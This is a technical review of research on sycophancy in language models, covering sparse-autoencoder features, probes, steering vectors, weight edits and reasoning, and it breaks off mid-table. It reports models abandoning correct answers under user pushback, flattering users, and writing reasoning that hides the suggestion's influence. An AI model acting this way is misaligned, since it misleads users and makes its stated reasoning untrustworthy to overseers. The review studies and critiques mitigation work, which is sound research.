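The encoder, the first half of an SAE, turns a vector x into a list of feature activations z, most of which are zero. The decoder then builds an approximate copy of the vector, x̂, from those activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps as

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned in training. The function σ enforces sparsity. In the SAEs used here, σ sets a feature's score to zero when it is below that feature's own threshold. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B held about 131,000 features, of which ten or eleven were active at a time on average.

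Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes the SAE to use fewer features. *Follow the Features* (2026) gives a common variant that penalises the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features.

This example uses a vector of three numbers, x = (3.08, 3.94, 2), and a dictionary of four features with invented labels. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the offsets are zero, every threshold is 0.5, and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying each entry of x by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the results.

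| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has stated an opinion | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Topic is chemistry | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Text is a list | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Text is in French | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.764 | 0 |

The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). This misses x by (0.08, −0.06, 0), a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.02, the loss is 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05. Switching on the list feature at 0.1 would make the reconstruction exact but raise the loss to 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, so training favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction with two active features.

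To remove the opinion feature, researchers set its activation to 0, decode, and add back the original error, which gives (0.08, −0.06, 2). To amplify it, they might set the activation to 10, which gives (6.08, 7.94, 2). Adding the error back preserves what the SAE failed to capture. The language model's remaining layers then compute from the edited vector. Other studies use the feature's direction as a steering vector, which has an effect even where the feature is inactive.

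*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes features as entries in a dictionary that researchers fit to a single layer after the model is trained. Attention heads, by contrast, are part of the model itself. Because each layer has its own dictionary, feature 3094 at layer 18 and feature 3094 at layer 19 are not related by their shared number.

### Finding a sycophancy feature

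The quickest way to find features related to sycophancy is to search their automatic labels, which are short descriptions that a language model writes after reading passages on which a feature is active. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) chose features by their labels before tracking them during reasoning. But a label can leave out some of what activates a feature. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found features in Gemma-2 models that responded to "African American", as expected, but also to "incarceration". Similarly, a feature labelled "agreement" could respond to any polite reply. Some features may have no clear meaning, as *Mood Matters* (2026) warns.

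Researchers can select features without relying on labels by averaging each feature's activation over examples with and without the behaviour, then taking the features with the largest difference. With few examples, most of the selected features may be irrelevant. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50 pairs of answers per behaviour. They classed more than 93.6% of the features in the vectors as noise, and the vectors captured only 42.2% of the relevant features. However, GPT-4o-mini judged relevance from the features' labels, so any errors in the labels also affect these percentages.

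A contrast can also find a real property other than sycophancy. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports "truthful" features extracted from sycophancy vectors, one of which was most active on the correct MMLU answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Such a feature may respond to correctness regardless of who proposed the answer. Many of the features that Pandey found to be shared between sycophancy and lying also responded to film reviews, which raises a similar problem.

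Researchers can also look for relevant features by comparing models instead of prompts. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI method that started from the features whose activations differed most before and after a problematic fine-tuning. These features are only candidates for causing the problematic behaviour, because fine-tuning can also change many things that play no part in it.

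The remaining approach is to train a linear probe on the feature activations and look for the features with the largest weights. The probe uses all the features together, but like any probe, it may rely on the wording of the examples.

### Choosing which neurons to retrain

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used a probe of this kind to decide which small part of a model to fine-tune. They encoded vectors from several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with SAEs, and trained the probe to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples. They used the SAE decoder to convert the probe's feature weights into weights on "neurons". They then fine-tuned only the neurons with the largest weights, about 3% of those in each model, on examples in which the assistant did not give in to the user.

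The "neurons" here are positions in the vector that the MLP block reads and writes, not the hidden units inside the block. Using these positions loses part of the SAE's intended benefit, because each one mixes many features.

In the paper's sample pair, the non-sycophantic prompt is a plain question about what the Die Brücke artists are associated with. The sycophantic prompt includes a claim that an expert panel has unanimously chosen the Impressionists and that the speaker is expected to agree. A probe could separate these prompts by detecting the mention of the panel, even if it detects nothing about whether the model gives in. The paper describes outlying probe weights but doesn't establish which concepts the features behind them represent.

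The main tests measured how often a model chose the answer that matched the user's view on questions about natural language processing, politics and philosophy. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues also chose neurons with an ordinary probe, trained on the same layers without a sparse autoencoder.

| Model | Questions | Before training | Neurons chosen with SAE features | Neurons chosen with ordinary probe |
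|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | NLP | 91.26% | 50.00% | 50.32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Politics | 50.22% | 79.60% | 86.41% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Philosophy | 90.35% | 50.15% | 53.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | NLP | 98.59% | 83.36% | 79.88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Politics | 74.20% | 86.13% | 92.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Philosophy | 98.71% | 60.81% | 69.56% |

The paper lists politics among the improvements, but its tables show sycophancy on politics rising by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The falls to about 50% are also ambiguous, because a model would score about 50% on balanced two-way questions whether it had stopped following the user or always picked the same letter. A test of general ability would help distinguish these two cases. O'Brien and colleagues report none, although they warn that training so few neurons can easily cause a model to forget other skills.

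None of the three question sets includes a stored fact for the user to override. The closest measure to a factual test is a score for accepting delusional statements, where higher is worse. This score rose from 2.90 to 3.30 in Gemma-2-2B and from 3.00 to 3.43 in Gemma-2-9B. A score for mirroring the user's position fell from 4.39 to 2.68 in the 2B model and from 4.25 to 1.80 in the 9B model.

The comparison with the ordinary probe is the best evidence on what the features add. The features gave lower sycophancy than the probe in five of the six rows above, but in Gemma-2-9B the probe did better on mirroring, delusional statements and favouring the user's ideas. The method changes how these models respond to opinions with or without an SAE, and the evidence that the SAE itself helps is weak.

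### A feature for being spoken to

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) looked for a possible precursor to sycophancy that they call addressivity, the quality of being directed at somebody. They suggest that a model defers when it detects that it is replying to a person, because post-training has taught it to satisfy that person.

They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. From 2,000 texts, they built contrasts for three cues: the model's own chat format versus unfamiliar ones, an instruction to respond to a user versus an instruction to continue a text, and "I think" versus "my friend thinks". For each cue, they kept the feature most strongly tied to an addressee and the one most strongly tied to the absence of an addressee. In the tuned models, these features came from layers 9 and 20 in Gemma and layer 23 in Llama.

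Two checks support these choices. New contrast sets with different wording led to the same features for the second and third cues. In most cases, removing the features' directions from the models' weights also made the models worse at identifying whom the next speaker in a group chat was addressing.

The instruction cue had the strongest effect when the researchers added its features to the residual stream. The table's middle column gives the share of correct MMLU answers that the model abandoned after pushback. The last column shows how much more often the model validated people than human commenters did, using posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and human readers had judged them to be in the wrong.

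| Model | Feature added | Correct answers abandoned | Validation above human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | None | 75.5% | 50.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Responding to a user | 85.1% | 81.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Continuing a text | 73.5% | 41.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 72.1% | 50.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Responding to a user | 75.4% | 62.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Continuing a text | 67.0% | 25.4 points |

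Across all the cues and tests, 58 of 60 comparisons in the tuned Gemma and 54 of 60 in the tuned Llama showed a significant change in the expected direction. In the base models, 4 of 64 did. Addressivity is therefore linked fairly consistently to sycophancy after post-training.

The link is much weaker for facts than for social validation. Adding the text-continuation feature reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 2 percentage points in Gemma and 5 in Llama. When Sun, Jun and colleagues added random features at the same layers and strengths, on 100 examples, Gemma's average rate ranged from 72% to 77%. Gemma's reduction is within the range that random features produced, while Llama's is somewhat larger than random features produced in Llama.

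Side effects were small, partly because the researchers chose only steering strengths that kept MMLU accuracy within 5% of its normal level. Steering with the feature for responding to a user lowered Gemma's accuracy from 71.5% to 66.6%. Features that reduced sycophancy changed accuracy by at most about 1.5 points in either tuned model and barely affected instruction-following and conversation scores.

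One experiment compared base and tuned models by taking the feature for responding to a user from each base model and adding it to both versions. The prompts proposed a wrong MMLU answer and asked, "Am I right?" In Gemma, the share of "Yes" replies rose by 36.4 percentage points in the tuned model and 2.5 in the base model. In Llama, it rose by only 0.4 points in the tuned model and not at all in the base model, although the tuned model's "Yes" logit rose by 1.8 relative to its "No" logit.

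The researchers then searched later layers for a sycophancy feature and measured how its activation changed when they set the addressivity feature to zero. On the MMLU prompts, it fell by 98% in the tuned Llama and rose by 6% in the base model. In Gemma it rose by 11% in the tuned model and 197% in the base model, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers had found the sycophancy feature by contrasting "Yes" replies with "No" replies. The user was always wrong, so "Yes" was always the sycophantic reply, and the feature may simply represent the word "Yes" rather than sycophancy. That is especially likely in Llama, where the feature came from the last layer (layer 31, counting from zero).

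The same study compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, with a further stage of training on preferences between replies. Tulu-3-8B, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B, abandoned 59.7% of its correct answers after the first stage and 37.9% after the second. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which the researchers trained themselves, the second stage lowered the rate by 7 and 4 points. This suggests that imitation alone can make a model yield to users often on factual questions. The preference data used here reduced yielding, but other preference data could increase it.

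### The dispute over feature steering

Researchers disagree about whether features are useful for changing a model's behaviour. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gives a model an ordinary instruction and steers it to include a concept, such as baseball, in its reply. Another language model rates the reply on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs and that prompting worked best.

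Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the features tested in AxBench had poor labels. They labelled features with the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and gave each feature its own steering strength, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them. On several forums, the features then performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The features still did worse than prompting.

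Both results can be right, because AxBench tested features under their existing automatic labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features that best matched a known topic. Reducing sycophancy with this method requires a feature for deference specifically, and the dictionary may not have a clean one. Neither experiment tested whether steering could restore a correct answer after a user's opinion had displaced it, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model.

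The direct evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more sycophantic on 50 open-ended questions. It gave sycophantic replies to 2% of them without steering, 4% when steered with selected SAE features alone, and 20% with an ordinary contrastive vector. Using SAE features to remove noise from that vector and add missing concepts raised the rate to 34%. The features were therefore more effective for refining the vector than for replacing it. But the gain over the ordinary vector is only seven replies, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each behaviour.

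Min and colleagues presented Sparse Activation Fusion, a method for reducing sycophancy, at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on interpretability. For each query, it estimates how the user's opinion has biased the feature activations and counteracts that bias, instead of applying one fixed vector to every prompt. *Sparse Activation Fusion reduces sycophancy via inference-time intervention* (2026), a secondhand summary, reports that sycophancy fell from 63% to 39% and that accuracy doubled when the user was wrong. The accuracy figure matters more, because agreement also falls when a model replaces the user's wrong answer with a different wrong one. Both figures are provisional until they are checked against the paper itself.

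Work on racial bias suggests that steering with features may reduce sycophancy less in realistic conversations than on short test questions. Ahsan and Wallace found that steering reduced racial bias in simple settings but was less successful on complex clinical tasks.

### Features and the late-layer shift

*When Truth Is Overridden* described the late shift toward the user's answer but used no SAE features. The two studies of sycophancy features above provide little evidence about the features involved in that shift. O'Brien and colleagues selected layers from 5 to 24 in Gemma-2-2B and from 5 to 33 in Gemma-2-9B because that combination best separated their examples, but the answer may change in other layers. Sun, Jun and colleagues had SAEs for only three layers of the tuned Gemma and seven of the tuned Llama.

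*Refusal and sycophancy under llamascope*, an unreviewed post on the forum LessWrong, compared plain MMLU prompts with versions stating that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. It examined layers 7 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, at each layer, picked features that pointed in roughly the same direction as the average difference between the two versions. It then estimated each feature's effect on the output by moving the feature gradually from its value on the plain prompt to its value on the pressured one and adding up the predicted changes.

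The strongest effect of any single feature began to rise at layers 14 to 15 and peaked around layer 18. This agrees well with the patching results of Kumarappan and Mujoo, who used the same kind of pressure and found that the correct answer began to recover at layer 14. The number of features that passed the threshold fit this pattern less neatly, with three at layer 7, four at layer 9, none at layer 13, and six at layer 17. The top feature at layer 18 averaged 1.02 on pressured prompts and 0.096 on plain ones at the same position, but it also responded to logical and mathematical notation. The SAEs came from the base model, and the author had not yet tested the effect of removing the features. Kumarappan and Mujoo did reset features at layer 19, which mostly weakened the wrong answer without restoring the correct one.

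Both of these experiments used a jury of AIs. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) studies how wrong hints from users affect MedGemma-27B, a medical model. It reports that the bias passes through different dimensions at different layers, so a feature that matters at one layer may not have an obvious counterpart at the next. Steering adapted to the type of prompt worked better than one fixed intervention, but it involved a trade-off between resisting the hint and retaining the model's own knowledge.

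None of these studies tracks features from layer to layer in matched plain and opinion prompts and then removes them to see whether the correct answer returns. Such a test could reuse the plain, opinion and label-swapped runs of Chen and colleagues. Researchers would list the features at the last position that differ between the plain and opinion runs at each layer of Llama, and drop those that also change in the label-swapped run. They would then reset the remaining features to their plain values, one layer at a time, and measure how much of helium's lead over hydrogen returns. As a control, they would reset random features of similar strength to see how much any disturbance of that size changes the lead.

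If the two-step account is right, features for the user's opinion should appear from about layer 12, and resetting them before layer 17 should make the model answer helium again. Resetting them at later layers should have little effect, because features for hydrogen would already carry the answer. To test whether the opinion features affect the hydrogen features, researchers could remove an opinion feature at layer 12 and check whether the hydrogen features at layer 17 weaken. Sun, Jun and colleagues ran a similar test with addressivity and their sycophancy feature.

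A negative result would be hard to interpret. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a dictionary may not contain every feature, and cite work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. The opinion could also be in the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers could check this by copying only the reconstruction error from the plain run into the opinion run. If that alone restored the answer "helium", the dictionary would have missed the signal.

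## Interventions that bring back the factual answer

Researchers usually score an intervention by how much it lowers the rate at which the model chooses the user's wrong option. This rate can fall without the model returning to the factual answer, because the model may switch to a different wrong answer or always pick the same letter. On four-choice questions, a fall to about 25% can therefore mean that the model is picking options without regard to the question. Accuracy is more informative, and a full test would measure it with a wrong opinion in the prompt, with a correct one, and with none.

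### Steering a few attention heads

Most methods for changing activations build on contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024 and tested on Llama 2. Its steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't. Researchers can't tell from this calculation which layer will work best, so they have to try different ones.

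For *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, the researchers took their directions from linear probes instead, because a probe's accuracy on unseen examples suggests where to intervene. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The probes learned to separate dialogues in which the model abandoned a correct answer from dialogues in which it kept one. Steering then changes a component's output h to

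h_steered = h + α · σ · w / ‖w‖

Here w is the probe's weight vector, so w/‖w‖ is the unit vector pointing toward sycophancy. In the earlier method that this formula follows, σ is the standard deviation of the component's outputs along that direction. The strength α is negative when the aim is to reduce sycophancy. For example, with σ = 0.5 and α = −10, the output moves 5 units in the direction opposite to w.

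| Intervention | Gemma, first answer correct | Gemma, second answer correct | Gemma, correct answers abandoned | Llama, first answer correct | Llama, second answer correct | Llama, correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 62.8% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 58.5% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 50.0% | 42.7% | 45.1% | 54.2% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
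| Probe direction, attention heads | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 50.0% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 53.8% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 51.8% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 52.4% | 39.0% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads gave the lowest abandonment rate in both models and barely changed the accuracy of first answers. The evidence is stronger for Llama, whose rate fell to 25.0% with the probe direction, compared with 42.7% with a random direction that also lowered it. Gemma's improvement is small. If the test set had 164 questions, which is consistent with the percentages, Gemma would have abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it.

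When the first answer was wrong, the user was right to doubt it. The study reports that Gemma without steering then corrected itself on 11% of all questions. It doesn't report the figure with steering, but it can be calculated from the table. With steered heads, Gemma gave a correct answer and kept it on 54.8% × (1 − 0.344) = 35.9% of questions. Its second answer was correct on 53.6%, so the remaining 17.7% must be corrections, which is 39% of the initially wrong answers. The same calculation gives 24% for Gemma without steering, and 25% without steering and 22% with it for Llama. On this small set, steering the heads did not noticeably stop either model from correcting its mistakes.

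Llama benefited much less on other questions. Its abandonment rate on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 58.8%, and telling it to stay truthful worked about as well, bringing the rate to 58.3%. Gemma's rate on MMLU fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, a slightly larger drop than on TruthfulQA. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%.

### Why a near-perfect probe steered badly

A probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and an MLP probe reached 97.3% around layer 10. Steering along either probe's direction helped little. Stronger steering didn't produce steadily larger effects, and steering several MLP layers at once damaged the output. With four layers steered, Llama's first-answer accuracy fell from 51.8% to 41.5%, and some replies became repetitive ("Einstein, but Einstein...").

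According to the researchers, attention heads carry the user's disagreement to the new answer, so changing the output of the heads that focus on the disagreement interrupts this route. This fits what patching has shown about opinion heads. However, adding a vector to a head's output only shifts what the head writes, not where it attends.

The wording of the replies may also have made the residual-stream probe look better than it was. Replies that yield to the user tend to open with phrases such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" A direction that marks apologies could therefore separate these replies from the others almost perfectly without controlling which fact comes next. One steered reply supports this explanation, because Gemma still apologised but then correctly answered that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus.

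The comparison between components was also slightly uneven. The researchers searched over both the number of heads and the strength of the push, and the chosen heads could lie in many layers, whereas each residual-stream intervention acted on a single layer. This flexibility could explain part of the heads' advantage.

Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier work raised the accuracy of first and second answers but left the abandonment rate almost unchanged. This direction had a slightly negative average cosine (−0.22) with the other steering direction, so making a model more accurate and making it less willing to yield seem to be partly separate problems.

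### Steering with the most influential words

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (July 2026) tries to build a cleaner direction by first finding the words that led the model to its answer. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.0-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts described one or two fictitious experts endorsing a wrong answer to an MMLU question. Six prompt layouts and five models gave 30 configurations, each with 855 prompts.

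The integrated gradients method measures each token's influence on the model's chosen answer. It changes the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real prompt and adds up how much each token raises that answer's logit. In 29 of the 30 configurations, this method gave the experts' text a larger share of the positive influence when the model agreed with the experts than when it answered correctly.

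To build the steering vector, the researchers took up to 50 prompts on which the model had agreed with the wrong claim. They replaced the five most influential tokens in each with padding and ran the prompt again. The vector v is the average difference that this made at the last position:

v = average of (h_full − h_padded)

h_new = h + αv, rescaled to the length of h

The intervention was added at layer 24 or 28 of 32, with α set to 5 or 7. Agreement with the experts fell in all 30 configurations. The largest drop was from 96.1% to 25.1%, with two experts and Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct. Average agreement fell from 79.2% to 41.0% across the ten configurations with two experts, and from 62.3% to 35.8% across the 20 with one.

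These figures are less impressive given that a model would score 25% by always choosing the same letter. At least nine configurations ended between 24.3% and 25.6%, and none ended lower. Three of them, in two models, ended at exactly 24.3%, which is the kind of repetition a constant answer would produce. The researchers used all three wrong claims for every question, so a model that always chose (A) would agree with exactly one of the three whenever (A) was wrong, whatever the prompt's layout. The study reports no accuracy after steering, so it can't rule out that the models were giving a constant answer.

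The vector v points from the padded prompt to the full one, so it represents the influence of the words that led the model to agree. This adds to the concern, because adding v with a positive α should strengthen that influence. Either the printed sign is wrong or the vector lowers agreement in some other way, perhaps by weakening information about the question. For example, if h has length 10, v has length 4 and is at right angles to h, and α is 5, then the added part has length 20. After rescaling, h keeps only about 45% of its original strength.

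The researchers also chose α and the layer using prompts from the questions they later scored, and they computed the vectors from the scored prompts. The experts' claims were all wrong, so the experiment didn't test how steering affects a correct claim. It supports the conclusion that a fixed vector can stop these models from repeating an expert's answer, but not that the models return to the factual answer.

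### A direction that failed its tests

A direction may also separate the examples used to find it but fail on new ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports this problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each model answered trivia questions and then faced four kinds of pushback in separate dialogues: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of dialogues and Llama in 43.1%.

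One study looked for a direction in the residual stream at the last token before the second answer. For each question on which the model switched its answer in some dialogues and held firm in others, it subtracted the average "held" vector from the average "switched" vector, then averaged these differences over the questions. In a pilot with 52 dialogues, the resulting direction separated the two groups in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance. But with 1,536 dimensions and only 52 dialogues, this method can separate almost any two groups it is fitted to, even randomly assigned ones.

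Aamir and Bin Adil computed the direction without any of the dialogues about one question, tested it on those dialogues, and repeated this for every question. They left out whole questions rather than single dialogues because dialogues about the same question share most of their text. They also repeated the whole procedure 20 times with the "switched" and "held" labels shuffled within each question, to see what scores meaningless labels produce. As a positive control, they used the same method to look for a difference that certainly existed, between prompts with and without pushback. They decided in advance that a direction would pass only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

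| Model | Score on its own examples | Score on unseen questions | Threshold from shuffled labels | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.708 | 0.548 | 0.581 | 1.000 |

Neither model passed, so Aamir and Bin Adil did not test an intervention. Under the protocol, a steering study should build a direction from one set of questions, test it on another, and compare it with directions built from shuffled labels. Attribution-guided steering doesn't meet this standard. The study of attention heads comes closer, since it compared its directions with random ones and tested them on other datasets. But a random vector is an easier baseline to beat than a vector fitted to shuffled labels.

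The null result is consistent with the evidence that a user's opinion reaches the last position. Both the switched and the held dialogues contain pushback, so subtracting one from the other cancels the signal that the user has objected, which the positive control detected without error. Comparing dialogues about the same question also removes differences in how well the model knows each answer, which probably strongly affect whether it gives in. The comparison therefore isolates whatever makes a model resist one wording and give in to another on the same question.

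A direction might also steer well without predicting which dialogues end in a switch. Aamir and Bin Adil note that in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, directions for character traits such as doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as targeted contrastive activation addition did, although they had little geometric overlap with the sycophancy direction. They also preserved accuracy when the user was right.

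An intervention that works against one kind of pushback in one model may not work against other kinds or in other models. In behavioural tests, Qwen yielded more often to simple doubt than to an emotional appeal (49.7% against 37.7%), while Llama did the opposite (37.8% against 52.4%). Grading replies by text matching can also make an intervention look more successful than it is. A program that searches for the correct answer, "Mars", would accept the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", even though the model has switched. Text matching underestimated switching by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.

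### Editing the weights

Steering has to be applied every time the model generates text, whereas changing the weights makes the effect permanent. In 2024, Wei Chen and colleagues introduced pinpoint tuning, which traces sycophantic replies to particular model components and fine-tunes only those. The feature-based fine-tuning of O'Brien and colleagues is a later version of the same idea.

Two papers from 2026 propose an edit that needs no training at all. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, examined eleven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and traced sycophancy in ten of them to a single weight matrix in one MLP block. More precisely, the behaviour depends on that matrix's dominant singular subspace. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

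W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part takes the incoming vector's component along one direction, v, multiplies it by a strength, s, and writes the result along another direction, u. The dominant subspace consists of the part or parts with the largest strengths. For example, if a matrix has strengths 10 and 2, an input with one unit along each v produces an output with 10 units along u₁ and 2 along u₂. Reducing the first strength by 30% lowers the output along u₁ to 7 and leaves the output along u₂ at 2.

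Compressing the dominant part lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in the ten models, and more compression always lowered it further. Amplifying that part raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the edit failed. Noël had predicted this failure from the model's weights, where the behaviour is spread over many parts instead of concentrated in the strongest.

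In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël chooses the layer and the size of the edit by calculating a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for each layer from the matrix's strengths. The ratio identifies the target layer without any examples of sycophancy. It also limits the size of the edit, because the relative change α should be much smaller than 1/SNR. If the ratio were 5, α would have to stay well below 0.2. Stronger compression harms other abilities, and the damage isn't proportional to the size of the edit. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, however, an edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

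The edit's steady effect across ten models and the successful prediction for Mistral are good evidence that the matrix affects agreement, but weaker evidence that its effect is specific to deference. The strongest part of a matrix acts on every prompt with a component along its input direction, whether or not the prompt contains a user's opinion. The forced-choice rate can also fall if the model develops a fixed preference for one option. If the neutral inputs contained no opinion, the 18-point rise may reflect such a preference.

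The result also appears to conflict with the patching studies, in which attention heads carry the user's claim to the last position. Kumarappan and Mujoo found no detectable role for MLP outputs at that position in Llama-3.1-8B. Both findings could hold if the MLP block acts earlier, at the positions of the user's words, and attention heads then copy its output to the last position. Patching this matrix's output separately at the user's sentence and at the last position would test that explanation.

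### Reasoning before the answer

Developers can also have the model reason before it answers, without changing its weights or activations. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (March 2026) tested six models on questions that came with a suggested answer, either the user's own ("I think the answer is...") or one attributed to a Stanford professor. On factual questions, the suggestion was always wrong. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how often they adopted the suggestion on factual questions they had answered correctly without it.

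| Model | User's suggestion, direct answer | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
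| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. When a user suggested an answer, reasoning moved Qwen away from the wrong option on 332 factual questions and toward it on 26. It moved Claude away from the wrong option on 49 questions and toward it on 159.

Part of the improvement comes from models choosing a third option, neither their original answer nor the user's. Across factual and subjective questions, Llama did this in 4% of cases when it answered directly and 31% when it reasoned. The researchers interpret this as independent thinking, but when the original answer to a factual question was correct, any third option is wrong.

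Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether the user's opinion affected its answer. On factual questions, the reasoning in sycophantic replies most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. The length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone were much the same as in reasoning without a suggestion. Even when reasoning led the model away from the user's error, the text usually didn't address the suggestion.

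To track this change inside the model, the researchers divided the reasoning into ten parts and applied the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. At each point, they measured the original answer's lead over the suggested one. The lead grew over the course of the text when reasoning restored the original answer and shrank when it led to the user's error. Some of this drift is inevitable, because the researchers grouped the replies by their final answers and the text increasingly reveals what that answer will be. It is more telling that the instruction to think step by step had already improved the original answer's position before the model wrote its first word.

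They also tracked sparse autoencoder features and found broadly similar trends. They describe this analysis as illustrative and don't treat it as independent evidence. They didn't try removing the features, so the analysis doesn't show that the features help cause the change.

### Uncertain answers and a warning against agreeing

The benefit of reasoning is less clear in a September 2026 study of newer models, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. Liu, Li and colleagues tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese search queries. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", so correct answers that become wrong can be distinguished from uncertain answers that become wrong.

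When the user stated a wrong belief, reasoning made correct answers less likely to change to "Uncertain" in all three models. It also made correct answers less likely to change to wrong ones in DeepSeek and Doubao, but more likely in Qwen. Reasoning made initially uncertain answers more likely to change to the user's wrong answer. With reasoning enabled, 56.1% of them did so in Qwen and 39.8% in Doubao. When Liu and colleagues ran 100 questions ten times, this rate in Qwen averaged 8.3% without reasoning and 39.9% with it.

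These percentages apply to few questions, because reasoning had made the models less likely to answer "Uncertain". When Qwen reasoned without a stated belief, only 9.5% of its answers were uncertain, so the 56.1% amounts to about 5% of all questions. An uncertain answer also gives the user no stored fact to override. Reasoning seems to push the models toward a definite answer, and they often adopt the user's when they have little other information.

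Liu and colleagues then added an instruction not to go along with the user's view unless the facts supported it, and tested it on users' correct beliefs as well as wrong ones. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Reasoning | No belief | Wrong belief | Wrong belief plus instruction | Correct belief | Correct belief plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.4% | 57.0% | 55.9% |
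| Qwen | On | 61.3% | 56.1% | 63.3% | 71.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek | Off | 51.5% | 47.4% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% |
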